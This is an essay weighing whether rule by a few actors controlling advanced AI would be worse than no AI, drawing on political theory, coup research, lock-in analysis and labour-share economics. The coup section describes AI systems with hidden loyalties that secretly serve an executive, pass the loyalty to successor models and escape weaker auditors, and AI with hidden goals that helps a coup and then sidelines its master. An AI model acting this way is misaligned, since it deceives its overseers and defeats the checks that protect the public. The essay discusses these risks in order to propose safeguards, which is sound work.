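# Power concentration from advanced AI: would rule by a few unaccountable actors be worse than no AI?

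## The claim and the worlds it compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing programs, reading scans or proving theorems. Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military control to fewer people, and advanced AI could cause one by giving its owners or commanders abilities that nobody else has. This worry applies even to AI that does exactly what its operators want, whereas much of the public argument about AI's dangers concerns systems that malfunction or escape human control. If a few people control advanced AI and nobody can remove or restrain them, most of humanity might end up worse off than if nobody had built it.

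Dean Ball, who works on long-run questions at OpenAI, makes a blunt version of this claim in *These Parchment Barriers*, presenting the view as his own. He argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that machines may soon end that need. He writes that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the individual autonomy that people would then lose.

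Taken literally, Ball's sentence means that no amount of benefit makes up for the loss. It leaves open how likely the loss is. Two further questions are how bad rule by a few would be compared with a world without advanced AI, and how bad it would be compared with a world where many people share control of AI. Answering any one of these three questions doesn't settle the other two.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has yet shown such a system, though Meta's chief AI officer warned in a November 2026 post that it "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

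An AI workforce is a large number of AI systems doing work that would otherwise need human employees, officials or soldiers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. An employer on that scale has to persuade its staff that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce might remove that need, and it could also be far bigger. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

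An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI systems do the research that improves AI. It could concentrate power because the developer that starts first might pull away from everyone else. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, as writing that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. How far the process will go is unsettled, and it might stall and let other developers catch up.

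### What counts as concentration, and who counts as unaccountable

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A claim that power has concentrated therefore needs to specify who gained this ability, over what, how far and for how long. Without those details, "power concentration" could refer to a software firm that dominates one market for five years or a general who takes permanent command of a country's army.

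Some definitions of power concentration are broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a panel of 272 experts, puts the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits under a single heading. That grouping suits a catalogue of risks but is less useful here, because a society could share AI's income generously and still leave all the decisions to a few people.

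The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours defines the extreme case much more strictly. Its profile, which Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 and updated that December, describes a small number of people ending up with "the power to make all of the ...". Stead and Hobbs offer a rival definition with three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it.

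The definitions classify some cases differently. If a junta took every important decision in the world but fell after eight years, Hadshar's wording would cover it, but Stead and Hobbs's would not, because the arrangement proved reversible. If one regime permanently stripped most of humanity of any political say while a few rival states still decided much for themselves, Stead and Hobbs would count that as extreme. It would fall short under Hadshar's wording because others still make some important decisions. The definitions also differ on a ruler who could crush everyone but never does. For Hadshar, holding the power is enough, while Stead and Hobbs require somebody to exercise it before it disempowers anyone. Below, "extreme" follows 80,000 Hours, with duration as a separate matter. Duration is usually discussed as lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the rulers, institutions or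 values for a very long time.

A ruler or company is unaccountable when the people its decisions affect cannot remove, punish or effectively constrain it. Voters can remove a government, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats elections as a limit on what a government can do and still stay in office. It adds that officeholders can also restrict voters, for instance by curbing speech. AI may help officeholders more than voters.

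Punishment depends on someone being able to force the release of evidence, which is why *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) includes independent oversight bodies with subpoena power among its proposals. A veto is the ability to stop a decision before it takes effect. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that developers of the most powerful AI systems have openly called the pace of development too fast and have said that none of them can slow down unless the others do. If they are right, even the people in charge of these companies lack a veto over the industry's overall pace.

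The remaining test is whether people can leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes corporate power as worst where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change providers or obtain a review. Having another product on the market is not enough if nobody can practically switch to it.

Extreme concentration of power, in its purest form, would fail all of these tests, while ordinary institutions pass some and fail others. For example, customers can leave a supplier but can't vote on its chief executive, and citizens who can vote may have no other country to live in.

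### Companies, governments and mixtures of the two

Corporate rule would rest on ownership, since a company that supplied most of the world's AI labour might grow rich enough to steer governments or ignore them. Under state rule, a head of government would command AI in place of soldiers and civil servants who might refuse orders, and in the most extreme case would use it to stage a coup of the kind that *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines. Societies have different defences against each. *The Digital Gorilla* contrasts the constitutional limits that constrain states with the fiduciary duties and antitrust rules that constrain firms.

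A mixture of the two may escape these defences. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* describes a growing fusion in which companies do not formally govern but build the systems governments use to see, classify and sometimes coerce people. Voters can remove a government and litigants can challenge a law, but neither has an obvious way to hold the contractor to account.

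Hadshar's profile contains an invented scenario of this kind. In 2029 an American firm, Apex AI, automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, consolidates all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but have no reason to, since their systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. Nobody cancels an election. The scenario illustrates why asking whether a company or a state would rule can be the wrong question, though it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

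In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. The author describes these numbers as gut estimates combined with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so they are better read as one informed person's ranking of the routes than as a measurement. They address only how likely concentration is.

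### Four worlds

In the no-AI baseline, nobody ever builds AI much more capable than today's. Present AI systems stay in use, and present governments stay in place. According to 80,000 Hours, over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. For people who already cannot vote out their rulers, the loss that the claim describes would be smaller, or at least different in kind.

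Delayed AI is a world in which somebody builds advanced AI some years later. Amodei asks for something like this when he calls for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress whom Common Dreams quotes, goes further and wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A permanent worldwide ban would lead to the no-AI baseline or close to it, while a ban that lapsed would be a delay. When a delay ends, the world still has to move towards either shared control or rule by a few, so the value of the delay depends largely on whether it changes the odds of each.

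Under shared control, advanced AI exists and many people and institutions keep real influence over its use. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, defends one form of it, in which several companies compete and open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run them, add a further check. Other forms, such as public AI infrastructure or legislatures with a working veto, would rely less on markets.

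In the last world, a few actors control advanced AI, though not necessarily through open repression. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes voters who keep electing whoever offers the best material benefits and accept this arrangement because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears.

Two further outcomes fall outside these four worlds. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity. Christiano puts the chance of this at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the other outcome, in which humanity gradually loses influence as economies and states stop needing human participation, without anyone having to seize power. The boundaries between outcomes are not sharp, since this process could leave either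 a few people or nobody in control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover and power-concentrating mechanisms as separate challenges, a useful distinction because the remedies differ. Comparing the four worlds means setting takeover aside, but an actual decision to build AI would have to take it into account.

The scores below are invented. They stand for how well life goes for people in general, on a scale from 0 to 100.

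| World | If rule by a few is mild | If rule by a few is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 |
| Delayed AI | 70 | 70 |
| AI under shared control | 90 | 90 |
| AI under a few | 60 | 20 |

AI under a few is much worse than AI under shared control in both columns, but it is worse than no AI only in the harsh column. With mild rule, people are 30 points worse off than under shared control but still 10 points better off than with no AI. So even a strong argument that concentrated rule would waste most of AI's promise cannot establish the claim, which requires a score below 50.

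Arguments of both kinds often appear together. Hadshar warns that concentration could bring tyranny and mass atrocity, and if that is true, the score might well fall below the baseline. She also warns that even a benevolent ruler would leave the future "much less good than it could have been", which is a comparison with shared control. A single score also doesn't show the disagreement over whether having a political say is valuable for its own sake or only because it prevents abuse. People on the two sides could agree on every fact about a comfortable, voteless society and still write different numbers in the bottom row.

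### Who holds what

80,000 Hours rates extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it still ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first. Its reasons are that the mechanisms seem fairly likely, almost everyone would lose politically, the harm could last a very long time, and only a few dozen people work on the problem. The reasoning is more tentative than the rating might suggest. Hadshar relies a fair bit on the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong, and she calls the more specific arguments brittle. She gives no overall probability and advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, since clumsy efforts could backfire. Because the rating is advice about where to spend effort, someone could accept it and still think AI is worth building.

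Ball calls concentration of power the largest category of risk in the long run, and Naam considers it the greatest risk.

Others think that a ruler with nothing left to fear might govern tolerably well, and that AI could make even people without a vote rich. 80,000 Hours presents this case as worth considering but does not find it particularly compelling.

Others expect power to stay dispersed, either because AI may prove less powerful than its builders hope or because rivals and regulators will keep any leader in check. Naam, who also holds this view, sees no natural monopoly in frontier AI and expects competition and open-weight models to make one less likely.

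Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. They say that anyone who asserts either must still explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. But they accept that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any meaningful say in where civilisation goes.

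## Political theory: why rulers might stop needing the ruled

Anyone who expects a few people to hold power permanently has to explain why the usual ways of correcting rulers would fail. Elections and courts, the most familiar of these, work partly because rulers can do very little alone. A president who wants to jail a judge needs officers to arrest her, guards to hold her, clerks to draw up a charge and taxpayers to fund it all, and will fail if enough of these people refuse.

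### What rulers have needed from other people

Even dictators depend on other people, which, as Davidson and colleagues point out, keeps some power spread across society. Soldiers can stay in their barracks or refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak a plan or carry it out slowly, workers can strike, and taxpayers can hide their income or move abroad. An officer who expects nobody to follow him also has little reason to attempt a coup. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

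A ruler doesn't need everyone, though. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out selectorate theory, an attempt to work out whom a ruler has to keep happy. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs, perhaps millions of voters in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a junta. Leaders can win support with private rewards, which only the coalition receives, or with public goods such as roads and courts, which benefit everybody.

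Suppose a ruler has 1,000 coins, and each coin spent on public goods gives every citizen a benefit worth a hundredth of a coin. Spending all 1,000 on public goods is then worth 10 coins to each person. If the ruler's coalition has ten members, bribes would give each of them 100 coins, so the ruler bribes them. If it has 1,000 members, each bribe shrinks to one coin, and public goods buy more support. The two options are equal at 100 members. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the theory predicts that rulers with large coalitions will provide roads and courts even if they are no kinder than other rulers.

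A ruler can also pay supporters less when they are easy to replace. In a one-party state where the party has a million members and the ruling coalition has fifty, any of the fifty who asks for too much knows that thousands of others would take the job. They also have good reason to stay loyal, because a rival who overthrew the ruler might not keep them on.

Selectorate theory explains less about why rulers ever let their coalitions grow. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. The poor could threaten revolt only in some years. An elite could promise them more money in a dangerous year, but everyone knew it could break the promise once the danger passed. The vote made the promise believable because it gave the poor some power in quiet years as well.

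In a simplified model, an elite can do nothing, repress the people or share power, and it picks the option with the smallest expected loss. Suppose the elite would lose 100 units in a revolution, which has a 30% chance of happening if it does nothing, for an expected loss of 30. It would lose 25 by repressing and 20 by sharing power, so it shares power. Now suppose automated policing cuts the loss from repression to 5. The elite represses instead, even though the people are as angry as before and their case is as good.

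Fear of revolt can't fully explain why states extended the vote. Women in New Zealand won it in 1893 without threatening a revolution. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) lists Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, alongside self-interest, among the reasons states came to care more about their people. Even if fear did win the vote, an elite might not be able to take it back once the fear had gone, because parties, courts and long habit now protect it.

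Military technology also affects how many people a ruler needs. Drago and Laine retell an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Once smiths learned to work iron, states could arm a large part of the population, and mass infantry replaced the charioteers. Power spread out and economic inequality fell. An army of machines might concentrate power again by reducing the number of soldiers a ruler needs.

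### What an AI workforce would replace

Before a ruler could do without people, AI would have to take over quite different kinds of work.

| Whom the ruler needs | How they can resist | What AI would have to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders, stand aside, change sides | Fight and patrol, and keep the machines running |
| Officials | Leak, delay, resign | Administer, investigate and enforce |
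| Workers | Strike | Produce most goods, including by physical labour |
| Taxpayers | Hide income, emigrate | Generate enough revenue without them |
| Close allies | Defect to a rival | Advise the ruler and supervise everyone else |

Drago and Laine think robots are further away than AI that can do office work, so clerks may become dispensable well before mechanics. A ruler with automated clerks and human mechanics would still have to keep the mechanics happy. In selectorate terms, the coalition would have shrunk to the people who do work AI can't yet do, and each of them might have more leverage than before. Davidson and colleagues expect machines to take over physical work eventually. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But they add that matching people at every task would require significant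 technical progress in robotics.

A usurper might not need to wait for full automation. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions where the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A partly automated army could therefore be enough to take power, even if running the country afterwards still required millions of people who could strike.

If the coalition shrank almost to nothing, the ruler would no longer have to spend money on bribes or public goods, and selectorate theory would no longer predict how the ruler treats people. A kind ruler could spend the money on hospitals, or a cruel one on monuments, without losing office. So the theory gives a reason to expect unaccountable rule, but whether that rule would be worse than no AI depends on what the ruler wants.

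The soldiers and officials whom AI would replace have a good reason to object while they still can. A general who helps a president build a robot army is helping to make generals unnecessary. The president can promise him a comfortable place afterwards, but the general has as little reason to trust that promise as the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model have to trust promises the elite makes under threat of revolution. Davidson and colleagues warn that a successful usurper could replace even the closest allies with AI. If the allies understand this beforehand, the elite may well split and the plot may fail.

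That protection works only if they see what is coming and can act together. Automation usually arrives in small steps, and each may look like an ordinary purchase of better equipment. An officer who objects alone may lose his job to one who doesn't.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 without advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues worry that advanced AI would remove the need for accomplices, which is the main obstacle to a coup in a stable democracy. They mean AI that outperforms top human experts at skills that matter for taking power, such as strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. In April 2025 they said this was far beyond existing systems. The people best placed to misuse it would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. The danger depends on whom the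 systems obey and who has access to them.

One of their three risk factors is AI that obeys whoever holds an office. During a stand-off, an army might buy autonomous weapons and train them to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. This could happen without the head of state announcing a plan to overthrow the constitution. If he later gave an illegal order, human soldiers could refuse it, but the weapons might carry it out because their training had not clearly ruled it out.

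Existing institutions would probably resist. Davidson and colleagues expect heavy scrutiny of military AI, pressure to make it follow the law, and caution within the armed forces. They think that war, or even the fear of falling behind a rival, could overcome this caution. Their examples are plausible but invented, so they don't show how often such resistance would fail.

Their second factor is hidden loyalties. An AI system might appear to serve an army or ministry while secretly working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If AI did most of the work of building its successors, one generation could pass the hidden loyalty to the next, and it might reach the armed forces years after the last good chance to catch it. Copies of one compromised system could staff a whole department, so no one would have to recruit accomplices one by one, as a human spy must.

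This threat was remote when they wrote. Building such a loyalty into a model took a lot of skilled work, and the deception that researchers had trained into models was crude and easy to find. Detection will also improve. Davidson and colleagues accept that hiding a loyalty may be no easier than finding one. They worry mainly that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models. If several developers' AI systems stay about equally capable, each developer can check the others' systems, and the risk looks much smaller.

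The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs could leave fewer developers able to build them, and a government might merge those developers into a single project for security reasons. Inside a project, executives might get unrestricted use of models that staff and the public can use only with limits. Davidson and colleagues think frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, because building a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. Naam disagrees, as mentioned earlier.

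How far one developer could pull ahead depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time thinking and programming and 40% waiting for experiments. Even if AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, research would speed up only 2.5 times, because the experiments would still take as long. A developer that reached this point three months before its rival would do seven and a half months' worth of work, at the old pace, while the rival did three. Once the rival automated the same work, the gap would stop growing at four and a half months' worth. If each improvement in AI also made experiments much faster or unnecessary, the leader might keep pulling away.

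A weak feedback loop would therefore help rivals catch up and make a surprise seizure of power by a company less likely. It would protect less against a president who already commands the army, because he needs an advantage over his own country's courts and legislators, not necessarily over other AI developers. Davidson and colleagues say their argument doesn't depend on there being a single leading project, though the risk is much higher if there is one.

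AI systems might also refuse to obey the usurper. Developers can't yet reliably control the goals of highly capable systems, and a system with hidden goals might help with a coup and later push its supposed master aside, a possibility Davidson and colleagues mention. This makes lasting rule by a few people less likely, but only by making an AI takeover more likely, so it shouldn't much reassure anyone deciding whether to build such systems. It would be better if AI disobeyed because developers had trained it to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them.

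Their proposed safeguards aim for roughly that. They want developers and governments to agree that AI should follow the law, that no single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy from several independent suppliers. More tentatively, they suggest banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that any uprising would be handled by human soldiers, who could still refuse to shoot.

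Enforcing such rules would require outside auditors who look for hidden loyalties, and security that holds even against a company's own top executives. A leader with the world's best strategic adviser would be less dangerous if the opposition had it too, so Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share information and some capabilities with employees, auditors, legislators from all major parties and, where it is safe, the public.

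Some of these proposals conflict with each other. Sharing a powerful hacking system widely makes a coup harder, but it also makes the system easier for criminals to get. Merging all development into one national project could reduce reckless racing and theft, but it would also create the exclusive access that helps someone plotting a coup. Another problem is who decides what the law requires in unclear cases. If every military system deferred to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. Courts don't have this power today, because soldiers would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government.

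A determined leader could remove many safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that changing some of them would require the other side's consent, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would never try unless seizing power were easy. They also think powerful people have a shared interest in acting early, before anyone knows who will be able to take over. They call the present risk alarmingly high but believe countermeasures could make it very low, though they don't give a probability for either.

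### Losing influence without a coup

Rulers could stop depending on people without anybody planning it. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, if imperfectly. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, boycotting companies and going on strike. Institutions also need human workers and thinkers to function, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second influence because we have never seen a society without it.

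They expect AI to weaken both. A company that insists on human approval of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the change will hand more work to AI. If a legislature tries to protect human jobs, companies can use their growing wealth to influence the legislature and the public. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens, who will find it harder to resist.

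In the milder version of this future, people stay rich, perhaps through state payments or investments, but gradually lose their say over what the economy produces. They might well be better off materially than in the no-AI baseline, but Kulveit and colleagues still regard this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards what it wants. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities. Owners and officials may also lose their say if they can't follow or overrule what their systems are doing.

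Drago and Laine describe a similar loss of influence but expect powerful people and organisations to remain in control, at least for a while. In their account, states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through votes or revolt. They call the loss of these incentives the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse, in which governments that live off oil or minerals have less reason to invest in their citizens. They think AI could be worse than oil because it won't run out and could replace the soldiers and officials that even an oil state needs.

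They also suggest watching how much of a state's income comes from AI companies. If those companies came to supply most of it, the curse would be taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. That figure doesn't show how governments would respond, but anyone can check it each year.

Pensioners are a difficulty for this argument. They produce little that a government can tax and cost a great deal in pensions and medical care, yet democratic governments compete for their support because they vote. People without jobs could keep their influence in the same way as long as elections worked. Drago and Laine would largely accept this. They point to Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and then spread the benefits widely, and conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping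 the curse.

Still, pensioners today are protected by more than their own votes. Younger workers have reason to protect them, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the state can't easily do without those workers. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, only elections would protect them, and Kulveit and colleagues would add that companies could gradually influence those elections. So I would not expect strong democracies to fail quickly, though they would have lost one safeguard, the state's need for workers.

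Even citizens who keep all their formal rights have to notice a problem and act on it together. In the threshold models that sociologists use, each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. Among ten unhappy people, one might be willing to protest alone, another might need one companion, another two, and so on up to nine. Once the first person protests, the other nine soon join. But if the police quietly detain the person who needed one companion, the first person protests alone, although the other eight are just as unhappy as before.

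AI could help a ruler find that person, or fill the news with signs that nobody else will turn up. Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable, and that controlling communications could help create this impression. Citizens can use AI too, for instance to check official claims or organise faster than the police can respond. Which side gains more probably depends on whether citizens can get systems about as good as the ruler's, and whether the ruler can cut off their access.

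### Whether such rule could last

War, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought down totalitarian states, according to *Stable totalitarianism*. To become permanent, a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, then get rid of outside competitors, internal resistance and unwelcome social change. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says this would be very hard and that no totalitarian state has come close.

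The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked whether these failures were inevitable or lucky. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005) while he was writing the chapter, he argued that a regime's survival depends on each generation of leaders picking successors who still believe in the system. If future leaders see freer countries, they may lose faith, but if they are shut off from them, the regime falls dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that the main dangers were technology that helps with succession and political moves towards world government.

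In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI might solve the succession problem. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A ruler could leave detailed wishes with AI systems that don't age and can work out what the ruler would have wanted in a new situation. Storing copies of these wishes in many places would protect them from accidents, and comparing the copies would correct errors. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given point in the data, a majority vote among three copies is wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%.

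Keeping the systems following those wishes is harder, because AI that learns from experience might change its values. A regime could consult a fresh copy of the original system before big decisions and test the others regularly. If that wasn't enough, it could ban philosophical inquiry and halt technological progress. The Forethought analysis treats continued compliance as less certain than preserving the data, but concludes that a regime willing to accept stagnation could probably last for millions of years on Earth.

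It isn't clear how much solving succession would achieve by itself. The same analysis cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Colleagues, crowds and foreign armies remove many rulers before old age does. The arguments for permanent rule therefore depend on AI also replacing disloyal supporters and defeating revolts.

Foreign rivals are another obstacle to lock-in. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime that controls one country can't stop its neighbours from inventing things, attracting its citizens or invading. Davidson and colleagues fear that a usurper in the country with the best AI might then dominate the rest. Other governments would have strong reasons to prevent this, and some have nuclear weapons. Lock-in for millions of years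 requires either one power to dominate the others despite their resistance, or most of the world's powers to agree to set up a common institution and let it defend itself.

Such a regime could watch people within its borders far more closely than past regimes could. If one person can follow the conversations of 50 others, watching 50 million people takes a million watchers, who need salaries, get bored and sometimes take pity on the people they watch. AI would remove the need for these watchers. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff, and a ruler with cheap AI could enforce old laws only against opponents.

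Distance also used to protect people from their rulers. A village several weeks' ride from the capital could ignore many of the king's orders. The sociologist Michael Mann, whom Drago and Laine quote, argued in 1984 that rulers in past societies had difficulty reaching anyone out of their sight, whereas industrial states can carry out their decisions throughout their territory. AI would extend this trend. A camera or drone that can recognise a person and act without waiting for an official would make even remote places much easier to govern.

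None of this shows that anyone would choose lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that it is feasible, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution that they couldn't later change. But a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of entering a state that nobody could leave were 0.1% each year, the chance of entering one within 1,000 years would be about 63%. The yearly chance might fall over time, and the permanent state might be a good one. A society could use the same methods to protect basic rights, or to keep everything stable except what people decide to change by voting.

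In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his own argument that this century could be the most important in history. He described his treatment of it as hand-wavy and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled part of that gap, mainly by examining whether lock-in is possible.

In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. This estimate covers every route to such a government, with or without AI. He also warns that turning to world government to deal with other global dangers could bring about this one. That warning would apply to any plan to stop or control AI through a single global authority.

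## Economic models: who would receive the gains

People with no influence over their rulers could still be rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might make goods so plentiful that everyone could live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. Economists have tried to model how much of that wealth would reach someone who owns no part of the AI.

Most people live mainly on wages. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings and companies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write that the capital share in developed countries has usually been between 20% and 40%. It recently reached 44% in American businesses outside farming. Models of AI's effects are mostly attempts to predict what that split would become.

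### Wages when machines can do the work

A third hammer is of little use to two carpenters unless a third carpenter joins them. When owners buy more equipment than workers can use, returns on equipment fall and wages rise. Economists then call labour and capital complements. Trammell and Patel think this is why the rich could not pull away indefinitely in the past just by saving more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But if hammers could work without carpenters, owners could keep buying hammers without needing more carpenters, and capital would be a substitute for labour.

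*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models how incomes change as AI's role in production changes. In the model, output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human thinking, and G describes how human and AI instructions combine. Production needs both machines and instructions, so the effect on incomes depends on whether AI can replace the human part of G.

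| What AI can do | Workers' share in the long run | Physical capital's share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people do their work | Stays well above zero | Stays below 100% | Falls towards zero |
| Do some essential tasks alone | Stays well above zero | Stays below 100% | Falls towards zero, perhaps after a longer rise |
| Do every essential task alone | Falls towards zero | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards zero, perhaps after a surge |

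As long as some essential task needs a person, that task limits the rest of production, and the wages of people who can do it rise. Trammell and Patel note that labour's share of income could even rise. Once AI can do every task, computers and robots are scarce instead of people. Software, like labour, then loses its share of income, because anyone with spare hardware can run more copies of it.

The owners of chips and robots might end up far richer than the company that trained the AI. That result depends on each input being paid roughly what it contributes, and Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power out of their model. A company with the only AI worth running could charge hardware owners a lot to use it.

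*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises a model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any human job given enough computing power. In the model, wages move towards the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and workers' share of income falls towards zero as computing grows. If a machine can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, an employer has no reason to pay her more than that, though she may keep her job at the lower wage.

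But the labour share can fall without workers' pay falling. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers earn 60 of them. If machines raise output to 10,000 and workers still earn 60, the labour share drops from 60% to 0.6%.

Wages may rise while the labour share falls. If automation doubles what a worker produces and cuts her share of it from 60% to 40%, her wage rises by a third. But if her share falls to 1%, she needs to produce sixty times as much to earn what she did before. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) study a competitive economy in which doubling every input doubles output. They prove that the labour share giving the highest wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, more automation raises wages. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are above it,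 and that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This is a good reason not to expect the next round of automation to cut wages, but their result also implies that more automation would lower wages once the labour share fell below the wage-maximising level.

Labour could also keep a substantial share if people keep doing some jobs. Walking and handling objects come easily to people but can take far more computing than mathematics does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this difference to Restrepo's model and finds that people could keep doing physical jobs for a very long time, or forever if computing power stops growing. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. If there are always enough harder tasks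 left for people, wages can rise forever. If machines become able to do every task people can do, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if machines displace workers faster than owners build new equipment for workers to use.

People might also invent new work. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued this in response to Trammell and Patel, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He points out that most farm work disappeared and people found other paid work. Trammell and Patel accept that some people may always prefer a human singer or athlete, but they reply that the labour share can still collapse if buyers regard the machine's version as a fairly good substitute, because spending won't then shift towards the human version as the machine's becomes plentiful. This depends partly on taste, and there isn't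 much evidence on it yet.

### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income went to capital, incomes would be roughly as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the public company shares held by households, while the poorest half owned 1%. Much of the poorest half's wealth is housing. An ageing family home can't be used to build robots or run AI, so it would probably gain much less value than a share in a chip company.

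The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The US figure for income before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest that Trammell and Patel found for any country in any year is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that full automation could produce a coefficient of about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return.

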